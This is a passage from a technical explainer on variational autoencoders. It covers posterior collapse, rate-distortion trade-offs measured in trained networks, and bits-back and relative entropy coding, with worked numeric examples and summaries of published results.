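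If the smallest variance were 0 instead of 0.25, the likelihood would grow without limit as s² shrank. The same is true for data confined to a lower-dimensional surface, so a learned variance can shrink towards zero on such data.

### Probabilistic PCA and the cause of collapse

Michael Tipping and Christopher Bishop published this model in 1999, before VAEs existed, as *probabilistic principal component analysis*. It assumes that each data point is Wz plus a mean and Gaussian noise of variance s². In its closed-form maximum-likelihood solution, the columns of W are the leading principal components, scaled by √(λ_i − s²) and possibly rotated among themselves, and s² is the average of the discarded variances. A linear VAE with β = 1 has the same optimum, without the arbitrary rotation.

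Lucas and colleagues used this equivalence to question the usual explanation of posterior collapse, which is that the KL term pulls the encoder towards the prior. They proved that the ELBO of a linear VAE has no local maxima beyond those of the likelihood. Wherever the gradient is zero, the encoder's mean is exact. If the decoder's columns are not orthogonal there, a tiny rotation raises the ELBO by improving the fit of the encoder's noise without changing the likelihood, so the point is not a maximum. Therefore, if a linear VAE gets stuck in a collapsed state, maximum likelihood would get stuck there too.

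A decoder column of zeros can grow towards component j only if λ_j exceeds s². With s² fixed at 10, all three latents of the example stay off, and the likelihood is highest with them off. If the model learns s² instead, s² falls from 10 towards the average variance, 3.42, which is its best value while all the latents are off. Once s² is below 8, the first latent starts to grow. The best value of s² is then 1.125, which is below 2, so the second latent grows too and s² falls to 0.25. Learning s² always turns on latents in this way when the variances are unequal, because their average is below the largest of them.

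The argument that the KL term does not cause collapse holds only at β = 1. With s² = 0.25 and β = 10, θ is 2.5, and the weight on the KL term makes the component with variance 2 collapse, although maximizing the likelihood would keep it.

To see how far this holds in practice, Lucas and colleagues first trained linear VAEs on 1,000 MNIST digits and found final ELBOs practically indistinguishable from the probabilistic PCA optimum. Then they trained deep VAEs with 200 latents on MNIST, with pixel values transformed to a wider scale, and counted a latent as collapsed if its KL term was below 0.01 for at least 99% of the images. The averages over five runs were:

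| Starting s² | Collapsed, s² fixed | Collapsed, s² learned | Final learned s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 74% | 1.32 |
| 1 | 27% | 48% | 1.18 |
| 0.1 | 3% | 29% | 1.19 |
| 0.01 | 0% | 23% | 1.19 |
| 0.001 | 0% | 27% | 1.21 |

When s² was fixed, more latents collapsed at higher values, as the linear theory predicts. Training with too high a value also lowered the ELBO, even after s² was corrected. Training with s² = 10 and then resetting it to the best value for the finished network gave an ELBO of −1,098 nats, while learning s² from a start of 1 gave −1,011. The results with learned s² fit the theory less well, because the final values were all close together, yet the share of collapsed latents ranged from 23% to 74% depending on the starting value. Lucas and colleagues suspect that deep networks have local optima that the linear model lacks.

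Their results on CelebA, a set of face photographs, are less regular. With fixed variances of 1, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.03, the share of collapsed latents was 3%, 75%, 33% and 0%, but the KL term rose at every step, from 213 to 267, 484 and 1,521 nats. In a deep network the number of active latents is evidently a poor guide to the rate, whereas in the linear model one follows from the other.

A popular remedy for collapse is *KL annealing*, which raises β from 0 to 1 early in training. Lucas and colleagues found that with a fixed s², annealing reduced collapse at first, but the collapsed solution returned as β increased. The linear theory would predict this, since the optimum depends only on the final θ. Annealing worked better with a learned s². A small β early on lets the latents become active, which lowers the error, and s² can then decrease before β reaches 1.

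### How much data the optimum requires

The exact solution averages the loss over the whole source, whereas real training uses a finite sample. In *High-dimensional Asymptotics of VAEs*, Ichikawa and Hukushima (2023) worked out the effect of sample size. They used the *spiked covariance model*, in which each data item has d coordinates and is the sum of a random signal with variance ρ along one fixed direction and independent noise with variance η in every coordinate. The covariance matrix therefore has one eigenvalue of ρ + η, and the rest equal η. The covariance of MNIST has a similar shape, with a few large eigenvalues and many small ones.

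The VAE is linear with one latent and s² = 1, so θ equals β. Ichikawa and Hukushima let the number of data items n and the dimension d grow without limit while n/d stays fixed. They solved the model with the *replica method* from statistical physics, which treats the training problem as a physical system whose lowest-energy state is the trained network. The properties of that state follow from the logarithm of a normalising constant, averaged over all possible datasets. That average is hard to compute, so the method instead averages the constant's p-th power, which is manageable when p is a whole number, and then lets p shrink to zero as if the formula held for every p. Nobody has a general proof that this step is valid, so they present their results as claims. Simulations with 5,000 dimensions agreed closely with these results.

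When n/d is very large, the latent is active for β below ρ + η, with a rate of ½ ln((ρ + η)/β), and collapses above that value. The paper defines distortion as half the squared error along the signal direction. This distortion equals β/2, so the squared error is β and the model traces the Gaussian rate-distortion curve. The rate and distortion also follow from the one-variable solution with λ = ρ + η and θ = β, so in this limit they don't depend on the replica method. The match holds only along the signal direction. If β is below η, the optimal code for the whole vector would also use bits for the other directions, which a single latent cannot encode.

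Ichikawa and Hukushima call the collapse inevitable when β exceeds ρ + η, whatever the size of the dataset. Most regularisers, such as a penalty on large weights, matter less as data accumulate, but the KL term does not, because every data item contributes its own. With ρ = η = 1 the threshold is 2. In their calculations, the error in recovering the signal never fell for any β above 2, however much data the model had. For β somewhat below 2, the error stays on a plateau until n/d is large enough, and the plateau gets longer as β approaches 2.

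These calculations include a weight penalty. Without one, a small dataset can keep the latent active when β is somewhat above the threshold, because the largest variance in a sample tends to exceed the largest variance of the source. With four items per dimension and ρ = η = 1, the largest sample variance is about 2.5 according to random-matrix theory, compared with 2 for the source. The effect disappears as the dataset grows, and in the paper's calculations without a penalty, the learned signal fades for β of 2 or more.

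For finite n/d there are three regimes. In the learning phase, the decoder learns the signal. In the regularised phase, its weights are zero. In the overfitting phase, which occurs when β and the weight penalty are small relative to the amount of data, the weights are nonzero but point in a direction unrelated to the signal.

Small datasets hurt most at high rates, where the rate-distortion curve of the trained VAE lies clearly above the Gaussian one, and the gap closes only when n/d is fairly large. A decoder estimated from few samples points somewhat away from the true direction, and the part of the signal it misses stays in the error no matter how precisely the latent is encoded.

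When data are plentiful, the best β for recovering the signal is η, because the decoder's squared weight is ρ + η − β, which equals the true signal strength ρ only if β = η. With less data, a larger β is better. For n/d between about 1 and 2.6, β = 1.5 gave a lower error than β = 1.

Ichikawa and Hukushima also trained nonlinear VAEs with two latents on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images. They measured quality by the *Fréchet Inception Distance* (FID), which compares generated with real images through the features of an image classifier. As the theory predicts, large values of β led to collapse, and with more data the collapse came at a higher β. The best β moved down towards an estimate of the noise level as data increased. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, a convolutional VAE collapsed at a β of about 26. These results support the predicted dependence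 on β and dataset size, but only qualitatively. Each FID score for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST used only 750 generated images, and FID measures neither the rate nor the squared error, so the experiments don't test the Gaussian curve itself.

### Collapse as a phase transition in nonlinear networks

*Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) derives a threshold for nonlinear networks directly. It starts from the fully collapsed state, where the decoder always outputs the mean of the data and the encoder always outputs the prior. The gradient of the loss is zero there for any VAE with a Gaussian decoder. If βs² exceeds the largest eigenvalue of the data covariance, no small change to the networks, linear or not, can lower the loss. This is the same threshold as in the linear case.

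Nonlinear changes don't help near this point because a small change to the encoder's mean, h(x), is useful only to the extent that it covaries with x. Among all functions of a given size, the one that covaries most with a component of x is proportional to that component. The proof by Li and colleagues assumes Gaussian data, but this argument holds without that assumption.

They tested the threshold on 8-dimensional Gaussian data with variances from 1 down to 0.5, using a nonlinear VAE with four latents. It collapsed completely at s² = 1, as predicted. They also fitted a curve to the KL term below the threshold, which allows a sharper test. At s² = 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 the curve gives about 1.1, 0.41 and 0.05 nats, and reverse water-filling over the four largest variances gives 1.1, 0.41 and 0.06. So on Gaussian data, a nonlinear network trained by gradient descent came very close to the linear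 optimum. The predicted threshold was 23.8 on small greyscale versions of CIFAR-10, and β = 22.2 on Fashion-MNIST with convolutional networks and s² = 1. Collapse occurred near both values.

Li and colleagues describe the threshold as a *phase transition*, like the freezing of water. The comparison fits the slope of the KL term, which jumps at the threshold, but the KL term itself goes continuously to zero.

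For strongly non-Gaussian data the criterion can mislead, because it covers only small changes. Suppose a source equals 10 with probability 1% and 0 otherwise, so its variance is 0.99. At θ = 1.5 the collapsed state is stable and has a loss of 0.99/(2θ) = 0.33 nats. Now suppose the encoder maps 0 to N(0, 0.8) and 10 to N(4, 0.05), and the decoder outputs 10 for any latent above 3.3 and 0 otherwise. The rate is then 0.10 nats, the squared error is 0.01, and the loss is 0.11 nats, a third of the loss at collapse. A VAE that starts near collapse has no downhill path to this solution, so training may end in collapse even though this solution has a lower loss.

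*Residual spectral instabilities in representation learning* (Li, 2026) extends the analysis to states where some latents are active and others have collapsed. In the linear model, a collapsed latent can become active again if the largest variance not yet covered by an active latent exceeds θ. In a nonlinear model, the covariance matrix is not enough to determine whether this can happen. For data on a circle, for instance, the two coordinates have equal variances, but one latent that encodes the angle leaves almost nothing for a second to encode.

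Li replaces the leftover variance with a number Λ, which measures how strongly a function of the data can covary with the part of x that the active latents leave unexplained. Suppose the decoder changes by a small amount u along the most promising direction, and the encoder by v. The loss then changes by

½(u²/θ − 2√Λ·uv/θ + v²).

This can be negative only if Λ exceeds θ. When no latents are active, Λ is the largest eigenvalue of the covariance, and in the linear model it is the largest eigenvalue that has no latent.

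Li tested this on 8-dimensional data from a mixture of Gaussians. As s² increased, a VAE with four latents lost them one at a time. The estimate of Λ was generally below s² between losses and came close to s² near each one. The experiment was small and used synthetic data. Li acknowledges that the theory describes only small changes around a given state, that this state must be found numerically because Λ depends on the trained networks, and that the theory would miss a jump between distant solutions. So nobody can yet predict the order of collapse for a set of photographs from its covariance matrix alone.

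All these results assume a decoder that adds independent Gaussian noise to each data value. *λ-VAE* (Demisse, 2026) reports that collapse is most severe with high-capacity decoders, such as those that generate images pixel by pixel. These decoders can model the data without the latent code, and the largest eigenvalue of the covariance sets no threshold for them. Two of the paper's models with such decoders reached nearly the same likelihood, 3.52 and 3.49 bits per pixel value, but differed by a factor of 6.2 in how much the decoder relied on the latent code.

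Demisse's remedy is to raise the encoder's standard deviation to a power above 1 when sampling the latent, which adds less noise than the KL term accounts for. This cut the number of collapsed latents on black-and-white MNIST from 16 to 1, but the KL term no longer measures the rate. For a Gaussian value of variance 1, with a = 0.866 and an encoder variance of 0.25, the KL term is 1 bit. With a power of 2, the actual noise variance is 0.0625, the latent carries 1.85 bits, and the squared error can fall to 0.077. This is below the 1-bit limit of 0.25 because the latent carries more bits than the loss includes.

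## Rate and distortion measured in trained networks

For a linear VAE on Gaussian data, formulas give the rate and the error at every β. For other networks and other data, researchers have to train the model and measure both, usually in four steps:

1. Choose a dataset, an architecture and a measure of distortion.
2. Train a separate copy of the model at each of several values of β, typically spaced by equal ratios.
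3. Average the KL term and the reconstruction term over held-out data, and plot each model as one point.
4. Discard every model that another model beats on both rate and distortion. The remaining points form the *frontier*.

Suppose five runs end at the (rate, distortion) points (2, 10), (4, 7), (5, 8), (6, 6.5) and (9, 3). The run at (5, 8) is not on the frontier because (4, 7) has lower rate and lower distortion. The run at (6, 6.5) is on the frontier, but it lies above the straight line from (4, 7) to (9, 3), so no β makes its weighted loss the lowest of the five. A sweep over β finds such points only when training stops short of the optimum.

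A measured point shows that a trade-off is achievable, but a better network might improve on it. A prior that fits the codes badly raises the rate, a poor decoder raises the distortion, and a poor encoder can do either. If two models have the same distortion but rates of 20 and 25 nats, the second may store more information, or it may store the same amount and have 5 more nats of prior mismatch. *How Neural Losses Shape VAE Latents* describes a curve from a β sweep as exact, but at best it is exact for that architecture and training procedure.

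### Twelve architectures on handwritten digits

The sweep by Alemi and colleagues set the pattern for later measurements. They used a version of MNIST in which every pixel is black or white, and measured distortion as negative log-likelihood. They combined two encoders, two decoders and three priors:

- The simple encoder output 64 independent Gaussian latents. The complex one added a *flow*, a chain of invertible networks that reshapes the Gaussian.
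- The simple decoder was a deconvolutional network. The complex one, PixelCNN++, generates an image pixel by pixel.
- The prior was a standard normal, a flow, or a *VampPrior*, a mixture of the encoder's own outputs for a set of learned artificial inputs.

Alemi and colleagues trained the 12 resulting architectures 209 times in total, with β from 0.1 to 10. The best negative ELBO was 80.2 nats, at a rate of zero, so the entropy of the data is at most about 80.2 nats. A sufficiently powerful model could therefore reach any combination of rate and distortion that adds up to 80.2 nats.

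One architecture, with the simple encoder, PixelCNN++ and the VampPrior, covered nearly the whole range:

| β | Rate (nats) | Distortion (nats) | Negative ELBO (nats) | Reconstructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 156 | 4.8 | 161 | Nearly pixel-perfect |
| 0.15 | 120.3 | 8.1 | 128 | Same digit in the same style |
| 1.0 | 6.2 | 74.1 | 80.3 | Usually the same digit, with details redrawn |
| 1.10 | 0.0004 | 80.6 | 80.6 | Unrelated to the input |

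The model trained at β = 1.0 turned a "2" into a similar "2" with a loop at the bottom. The model trained at β = 1.10 turned an "8" into a "3", though its output looked like good handwriting. Their negative ELBOs differ by only 0.3 nats, although only the first model uses its code. On Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters from many alphabets, 14 models had negative ELBOs within about 0.9 nats of the best one, but their rates ranged from 0.0074 to 10.92 nats.

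The top rows of the table are far from the ideal line. At β = 0.1 the negative ELBO is about twice 80.2, and new images drawn from the prior were poor. All 12 architectures performed poorly at high rates, which Alemi and colleagues attributed to weak priors. The decoder mattered most at the lowest rates, where the simple decoder failed. Above 22 nats, which is roughly the entropy of the random pixel sampling that made the images black and white, the two kinds of decoder had similar frontiers. Changing the encoder or the prior had no systematic effect on the frontier.

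With β = 1, the models with the powerful decoder generally did not use their codes. Alemi and colleagues recommended lowering β below 1 for such decoders, and reporting rate and distortion separately.

### Setting the rate or the error in advance

On a straight frontier, no value of β selects a single point, as the likelihood interpretation implies. Alemi and colleagues tested a remedy on a toy problem in which a hidden variable takes one of two values, with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, and a noisy observation of it carries 0.5 nats of information about its value. The networks were flexible enough to model the data perfectly with or without a code.

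Ordinary ELBO training matched the data distribution but kept only 0.0002 nats in the code. The same model trained with the loss D + |σ − R|, with a target rate σ of 0.5 nats, also matched the data and kept 0.4999 nats. Its codes formed two clusters with about 70% and 30% of the probability, as in the true structure. Dozens of random starting points gave essentially the same results.

The experiment used the true value of 0.5, which is unknown for real data. On the ideal line D + R = H, the loss equals H − σ at every rate from σ up to H, so the target σ is only the lowest of many equally good rates. Training probably stopped there because it approached from lower rates, where raising the rate still reduced the loss. A weight above 1 on the penalty would make the target the only minimum.

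Rezende and Viola (2018), in *Taming VAEs*, fixed the distortion instead, because it is easier to decide how accurate a reconstruction should be than how many nats a code should hold. Their method, GECO, minimises the KL term subject to an expected error of at most T, using the loss

KL + κ(‖x − x̂‖² − T).

After each batch, the algorithm updates a running average of the excess error and multiplies κ, the weight on the error, by an exponential of that average. κ therefore rises while the error is above T and falls while it is below. For Gaussian components with variances (8, 2, 0.25) and T = 1.25, κ should settle at 1, giving a water level of 0.5 and a rate of 3 bits.

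Rezende and Viola trained a model on CIFAR-10 with the ELBO until its mean squared error was 0.00029, then trained the same architecture with GECO to the same error. The GECO model had a lower average KL term. In a different architecture, GECO reduced the mismatch between the aggregated posterior and the prior from 725.2 to 45.3 nats on CIFAR-10. This comparison is harder to interpret because the ELBO models generally reconstructed the data more accurately, so part of the drop may reflect a lower rate.

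*Learning Hierarchical Priors in VAEs* (2019) points out that GECO's objective is guaranteed to be the ELBO only when the multiplier is 1. This matters less under squared error, where using a multiplier κ is equivalent to training an ordinary VAE with decoder variance 1/(2κ).

Researchers still train VAEs to target rates. *Taming Audio VAEs via Target-KL Regularization* (2026) sets the KL term of an audio VAE to match a chosen bitrate, so the model can be compared with codecs whose bitrate follows from the size and number of their codebooks. At 7.68 kilobits per second and 40 latent vectors per second, each vector gets 192 bits (133 nats), an average of 1.5 bits for each of its 128 dimensions.

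### Letting the data set the decoder variance

Learning the decoder variance sets a point on the curve without a sweep over β. Rybkin and colleagues compared their σ-VAE with a β sweep on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs. The best of five values of β from 0.001 to 10 was 0.01, with an FID of 27.9 (lower is better). The σ-VAE's variance was equivalent to β = 0.006. Its FID was 22.3 when gradient descent learned the variance and 27.3 when a formula set it. The values in the sweep were ten times apart, so a finer sweep might have matched the σ-VAE.

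The rate is the sum of the information the latents carry about the data and the mismatch between the latents' overall distribution and the prior. Lowering β increased the information, but below a certain value the mismatch rose quickly and samples from the prior got worse. The σ-VAE ended training close to that point.

A more flexible decoder, with a separate variance for every pixel, improved the bound on the negative log-likelihood for SVHN from −3,349 to −3,592 nats but produced worse samples, raising the FID from 22.3 to 114.7. Rybkin and colleagues suspect that such a model concentrates on the few pixels it can predict very precisely. In a related test on MNIST, the mismatch grew to only about 4 nats. Though small next to a total in the thousands, a mismatch of that size can mean that only about one prior draw in 50 lands where the encoder puts its codes.

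### Curves for a finished generator

Sweeping β trains a new decoder at each value, so the resulting rate-distortion curve describes an architecture. *Evaluating Lossy Compression Rates of Deep Generative Models* (Huang, Makhzani and colleagues, 2020) instead measures the curve of one trained model, with its decoder and prior fixed. This also works for *generative adversarial networks* (GANs), which have no encoder and learn to produce images that a second network cannot tell from real ones.

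For each image x and each price κ, the best code distribution is the exact Blahut–Arimoto map, proportional to the prior times exp(−κ · error). *Annealed importance sampling* approximates it as follows:

1. Draw several codes from the prior, which is the best distribution at κ = 0.
2. Raise κ slightly, reweight the codes, and move each one by a few random steps suited to the new distribution.
3. Record the weighted average error D, and estimate the normalising constant Z from the average weight.
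4. Compute the rate as −ln Z − κD, and repeat from step 2.

The procedure already passes through every κ, so estimating a whole curve takes about as much computation as estimating the likelihood once. In expectation, the estimated curve lies on or above the model's true curve. On a linear VAE, the estimate agreed closely with the exact solution. On simulated data, where both upper and lower bounds on ln Z are available, the two bounds differed by at most 0.54 nats for the VAEs and 3.7 nats for the GANs.

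On MNIST, VAEs had lower errors than GANs with the same decoder architecture at medium and high rates. Adding latent dimensions reduced the error of both models at high rates. At low rates, it increased the error of VAEs but not of GANs. Huang and colleagues suspect that much of the latent space of large VAEs decodes to garbage, so a few bits are not enough to reach a realistic image.

They also damaged a trained VAE by replacing 99% of its prior with a much wider distribution, so that nearly all samples were garbage. This change can lower the log-likelihood by at most ln 100 ≈ 4.6 nats, but it made the rate-distortion curve much worse at low rates. In a separate test, they blurred the decoder's output. This raised the error at high rates and lowered it at low rates, because a blurred image is a safer guess under squared error. A model can therefore have lower error at low rates even though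 its images look worse.

Huang and colleagues also estimated the same curves with trained encoders. The estimates were somewhat too high for VAEs and useless for GANs, where they even put the models in the wrong order. They failed for GANs because the best code distribution for a GAN has many separate peaks, which a single Gaussian cannot match.

### One network for the whole curve

A sweep over eight values of β takes eight training runs. *Multi-Rate VAE* (Bae, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) instead trains one network that takes β as an input. Each training step samples β between 0.01 and 10, uniformly on a logarithmic scale, and multiplies the signals in each layer by gates that depend on ln β.

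The linear VAE explains the form of the gates. With s² = 1, the optimal decoder weight for a component of variance λ is √(λ − β), which can be written as

√λ · √(1 − exp(ln β − ln λ)).

The first factor is an ordinary weight, and the second is a gate that depends on β. For λ = 8 and β = 0.5, the gate is 0.97 and the product of the two factors is 2.74, which matches the exact solution. At β = 8 the gate is zero and the latent collapses. Bae and colleagues proved that gates of this kind, with a different function of β in the encoder, can represent the optimal linear VAE at every β, and they used the same gates in deep networks.

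In a timing comparison, one β-VAE took 4,836 seconds to train, eight took 38,492, and the multi-rate network took 5,040. The multi-rate network's rate-distortion curves were close to those of separately trained models on image and text data, and better on MNIST, Omniglot and CelebA. It also kept more latents active at high β. These comparisons are only with other trained VAEs, so they don't show how far either method is from Shannon's limit.

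### An exact rate

All these methods use the KL term, or an estimate of it, as the rate, so prior mismatch counts towards the rate. The echo noise of Brekelmans and colleagues removes the mismatch and gives the mutual information itself. With 32 latents and β = 1, the results in nats were:

| Dataset | Model | Rate | Distortion | Negative ELBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary MNIST | Echo | 26.4 | 62.4 | 88.8 |
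| Binary MNIST | VAE | 26.2 | 63.6 | 89.8 |
| Binary MNIST | VAE with VampPrior | 26.3 | 63.0 | 89.3 |
| Omniglot | Echo | 30.2 | 84.4 | 114.6 |
| Omniglot | VAE | 30.5 | 86.5 | 117.0 |
| Omniglot | VAE with VampPrior | 30.8 | 84.3 | 115.1 |

A learned prior recovered much of the advantage of echo noise, which suggests that a good part of the ordinary VAE's disadvantage came from its fixed prior. On Fashion-MNIST, the VAE with the VampPrior was slightly better than the echo model. Echo noise had a larger advantage at very high rates, where its distortion was 3 to 5 nats lower at the same rate.

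Echo noise is a sum of shrinking copies of other encoded data items. At zero rate the copies would not shrink, so the sum would not converge. Brekelmans and colleagues therefore limited the noise, which set a minimum achievable rate, and performance dropped near that minimum.

### Recent sweeps

In many current image generators, a VAE compresses the image and a *diffusion model*, which generates data by removing noise step by step, learns the distribution of the latents. According to *Taming Sampling Perturbations with Variance Expansion Loss for Latent Diffusion Models* (2026), most such systems set β very low, such as 10⁻⁶, to keep reconstructions accurate. The encoder then adds so little noise that the code is almost deterministic. If the noise has a standard deviation 1% of the signal's, each latent can carry about 6.6 bits.

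*Diffusable Latents from Structure-Agnostic Distillation* (2026) treats the KL term at this weight as a light regulariser that bounds the scale of the latents. The diffusion model serves as the prior, so a KL term measured against a standard normal can greatly overstate the information in the latents.

The choice of KL weight still affects image quality. *SpeeDiff* (2026) compared six weights from 0 to 10⁻⁴ on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and the diffusion model generated the best images at 10⁻⁵. A weight of zero preserved reconstruction quality but harmed generation, and too large a weight harmed both. These weights can be compared with those of other systems only if the losses have the same scale.

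Psychologists have also used sweeps over β to measure how lossy the compression of an image is. *A compressed code for memory discrimination* (2025) scores each image by its average reconstruction error across a range of β.

### Rate and the quality of a representation

A code can carry no more information about an image's label than about the image itself, so the rate limits what the code can be used for. Identifying one of ten equally common digits takes ln 10 ≈ 2.3 nats, so the MNIST model with a rate of 0.0004 nats could not do it. The model with 6.2 nats had enough capacity to encode the digit and some of its style.

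The strongest recent evidence that a higher rate helps comes from *A Rate-Distortion Perspective on the Emergence of Number Sense*. D'Amato, Nuzzi and colleagues trained β-VAEs at 14 target rates from 50 to 5,000 nats on images of 1 to 50 black squares, without count labels, then fitted a linear regression to predict the count from the latents. The regression's error fell as the target rate rose, following a power law that levelled off, and averaged 1.71 squares at 5,000 nats. At low rates the regression underestimated the count in images with many squares, as people do when they see an image only briefly.

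These images contain only squares, so nearly everything a code can store about them helps with counting. A photograph has far more detail irrelevant to any given task, and a code could use its whole rate on texture. Squared error favors this when the texture has a large variance.

The rate also doesn't measure how easily a simple readout can use the code. Any reversible scrambling of the latents leaves the mutual information unchanged, but a linear regression that worked before may fail afterwards. Among the MNIST models near the frontier, Alemi and colleagues found one whose rate was high enough to encode both the content and the style of a digit, but which did not seem to have learned to separate them.

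Lowering the rate does not reliably make individual latents match separate properties of the data either. Brekelmans and colleagues tested for this match on images of simple shapes, using properties such as position and size. When the properties were statistically dependent, raising β from 1 to 8 lowered the echo model's score from 0.70 to 0.56 and the VAE's from 0.60 to 0.56.

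## Sending the latent code in as many bits as the loss counts

The KL term in a VAE's loss represents the length of a message that encodes the latent. But the latent is drawn from a Gaussian, so it is a real number with infinitely many digits, and it isn't obvious that it can be sent in so few bits.

In the optimal linear VAE for a standard normal value with an error of 0.25, the encoder maps a data value of 1 to a Gaussian with mean 0.87 and variance 0.25, and the KL term is 1 bit. Writing a sample from this Gaussian to three decimal places, with a code designed for the prior, takes 12.0 bits on average, and every further decimal place adds 3.3 bits. Of the 12.0 bits, 11.0 are the entropy of the encoder's distribution at that precision, and they only identify which sample was drawn. Bits-back coding sends these 11 bits but uses them to carry other data, while relative entropy coding avoids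 sending them.

### Getting the noise bits back

In bits-back coding, the sender uses other data waiting to be sent, such as a compressed file, to choose the latent. Well-compressed data looks like random bits, so the choice is effectively random. The receiver later works out which bits led to that choice, and so recovers the data.

Suppose a latent has eight possible values, equally likely under the prior. For one image, the encoder assigns probability 1/4 to each of four values, and the decoder gives the image probability 1/32 under each of the four.

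1. The sender takes 2 bits of the other data and uses them to pick one of the four latents.
2. The sender encodes the image with the decoder's distribution for that latent, which takes 5 bits.
3. The sender encodes the latent with the prior, which takes 3 bits.
4. The receiver decodes the latent and then the image.
5. The receiver runs the encoder network on the image, gets the same four candidates, and reads the 2 bits from which one the sender picked.

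The message has 8 bits, but 2 of them delivered other data, so the image cost 6. The KL term is 1 bit, since the encoder narrows eight values down to four, and the reconstruction term is 5 bits. For any model, the net cost is the average over z of

−log p(x|z) − log p(z) + log q(z|x),

which is the negative ELBO. *Lossless compression with state space models using bits back coding* describes the saving as the removal of a redundancy, and that 2021 paper puts it simply: without the refund, the sender effectively sends the latent twice, because a receiver who has the image can work out the latent from it.

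With continuous latents, the sender and receiver divide the latent space into the same small buckets. Finer buckets increase the number of bits needed to send the latent, but the number of bits the receiver recovers increases by the same amount. In the Gaussian example, sending the latent to three decimal places takes 12.0 bits, and the receiver recovers 11.0. Townsend, Bird and Barber (2019), in *Practical Lossless Compression with Latent Variables using Bits Back Coding*, found negligible gains beyond 16 bits of precision per latent.

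Chris Wallace in 1990 and Hinton and van Camp in 1993 described the method as a thought experiment. Frey and Hinton implemented it for discrete latents in the following years, and in 1997 Frey described how to chain items, so that the compressed form of one image serves as the other data for the next. Chaining is hard to do with arithmetic coding, the standard way to turn probabilities into bits, because an arithmetic decoder reads symbols in the order the encoder wrote them. The receiver needs the opposite order, because decoding the last image recovers the bits that describe the one before it. Frey's workaround wasted between 2 and 32 bits per image. Townsend and colleagues removed this loss by using *asymmetric numeral systems*, a newer coder that decodes the last symbol first.

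They trained small VAEs on MNIST and compressed the test images, with these results in bits per pixel:

| Images | Negative ELBO | Bits-back | bz2 | gzip | PNG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black and white | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| Greyscale | 1.39 | 1.41 | 1.42 | 1.64 | 2.79 |

For lossless compression, the loss therefore matches the actual number of bits to within about 1%. The remaining gap may come partly from the mismatch between the aggregated posterior and the prior. The encoder needs random bits to choose the next image's latent, and it uses the bits left by encoding the previous latent with the prior. Those bits are perfectly random only if latents follow the prior. Townsend and colleagues found that this effect was small on MNIST.

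Starting the chain took around 400 bits because the first image has no earlier image to draw on. That is about as much as two or three black-and-white images take at 0.19 bits per pixel. It hardly matters for 10,000 images but would ruin the compression of a single image. *Bit-Swap* (2019) and *HiLLoC* (2019) extend the method to VAEs with several layers of latents.

None of this helps with lossy compression. In step 5 the receiver needs the exact image to compute the encoder's distribution, but a lossy receiver has only a reconstruction. If the data value is 1 and the reconstruction is 0.95, the receiver cannot find the mean of 0.87 that the sender used, so it cannot recover the 11 bits. It could recover them if the sender also sent the missing detail, but the length of that message is the reconstruction term, and the compression would then be lossless.

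### Choosing from a shared list of random samples

Lossy compression needs a way to send the latent without encoding its noise. The receiver needs only a sample from the right distribution, not a particular one. The sender and receiver can therefore use a shared random seed to generate the same list of samples in advance, and the sender can transmit the position of a suitable one. This is *relative entropy coding*, also called *channel simulation* because the receiver gets a value that looks as if it had passed through a noisy channel.

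Picking the sample closest to the encoder's mean would not give the right distribution. Li and El Gamal (2017), in *Strong Functional Representation Lemma and Applications to Coding Theorems*, introduced a selection rule that does, the *Poisson functional representation*:

1. Both sides draw latents z₁, z₂, … from the prior and give them increasing time stamps T₁, T₂, …, whose gaps are random with an average of 1 (an exponential distribution).
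2. The sender computes the density ratio r(z) = q(z|x)/p(z) for each latent and divides its time stamp by it.
3. The sender transmits the position K of the latent with the smallest result, and the receiver looks it up.

With the data value of 1 from before, suppose the list starts with latents of −0.40, 1.10 and 0.30 at times 0.7, 1.5 and 2.9. Their density ratios are 0.09, 3.28 and 1.10, so their scores are 8.0, 0.46 and 2.6. The second score is the lowest, so the sender transmits K = 2. The sender can stop at the third latent because the density ratio never exceeds 3.30, so no latent with a time above 1.51 can score below 0.46.

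The latent this rule selects follows the encoder's distribution q(z|x) exactly. Before the division, latents near a value z arrive at a rate proportional to p(z). Dividing their arrival times by r(z) multiplies this rate by r(z), which makes it proportional to q(z|x), so the first arrival is a draw from q(z|x).

### What the position costs

Li and El Gamal's bound on the message length starts from the winning score s, which is exponentially distributed with mean 1. The winner's time stamp is s · r(z), and about one latent arrives per unit of time, so on average at most s · r(z) latents precede it in the list. The average of log₂ K is therefore at most the average of log₂(r(z) + 1), which exceeds the KL divergence by at most 1.53 bits. The bound holds even if the overall distribution of latents differs from the prior, so in a VAE it covers the whole KL term, including the part due to that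 mismatch.

K is a whole number with no upper limit, so the message must also make clear where it ends. A positive whole number whose log₂ averages L has an entropy of at most L + log₂(L + 1) + 1 bits. Li and El Gamal combine the two steps into

I + log₂(I + 1) + 4

bits of entropy, where I is the mutual information, and a practical code for K adds at most 1 bit. They also give an example in which the logarithm is unavoidable.

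Li (2026), in *The Optimal Constant for One-Shot Channel Simulation and Strong Functional Representation Lemma*, reduced the entropy bound to I + log₂(I + 4) + 0.24. Li also proved that, for large I, the best possible bound of this kind is I + log₂ I + 0.08, apart from terms that vanish. The AI model GPT-6 Astra found the key arguments for these proofs. Including the extra bit for the code, the bounds give:

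| Information I | Extra bits, 2017 bound | Extra bits, 2026 bound | 2026 extra as a share of I |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 bits | 7 | 4.05 | 135% |
| 16 bits | 9.1 | 5.6 | 35% |
| 65,536 bits | 21 | 17.2 | 0.03% |

The last row is for the 256 × 256 image patch discussed earlier. Its 21 extra bits are 0.00032 bits per pixel, as Lei and colleagues calculated, and the 2026 bound lowers this to 0.00026. For long blocks of independent values, the message length is easier to predict, and the number of extra bits drops to about half a logarithm. For 65,536 independent Gaussian values at 1 bit each, another bound of Li's gives fewer than 10 extra bits.

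So the KL term is close to the actual message length for a large image, but it is a poor estimate for a code of a few bits. These bounds cover only the length of the message, not the computation needed to find K.

### Why the search takes so long

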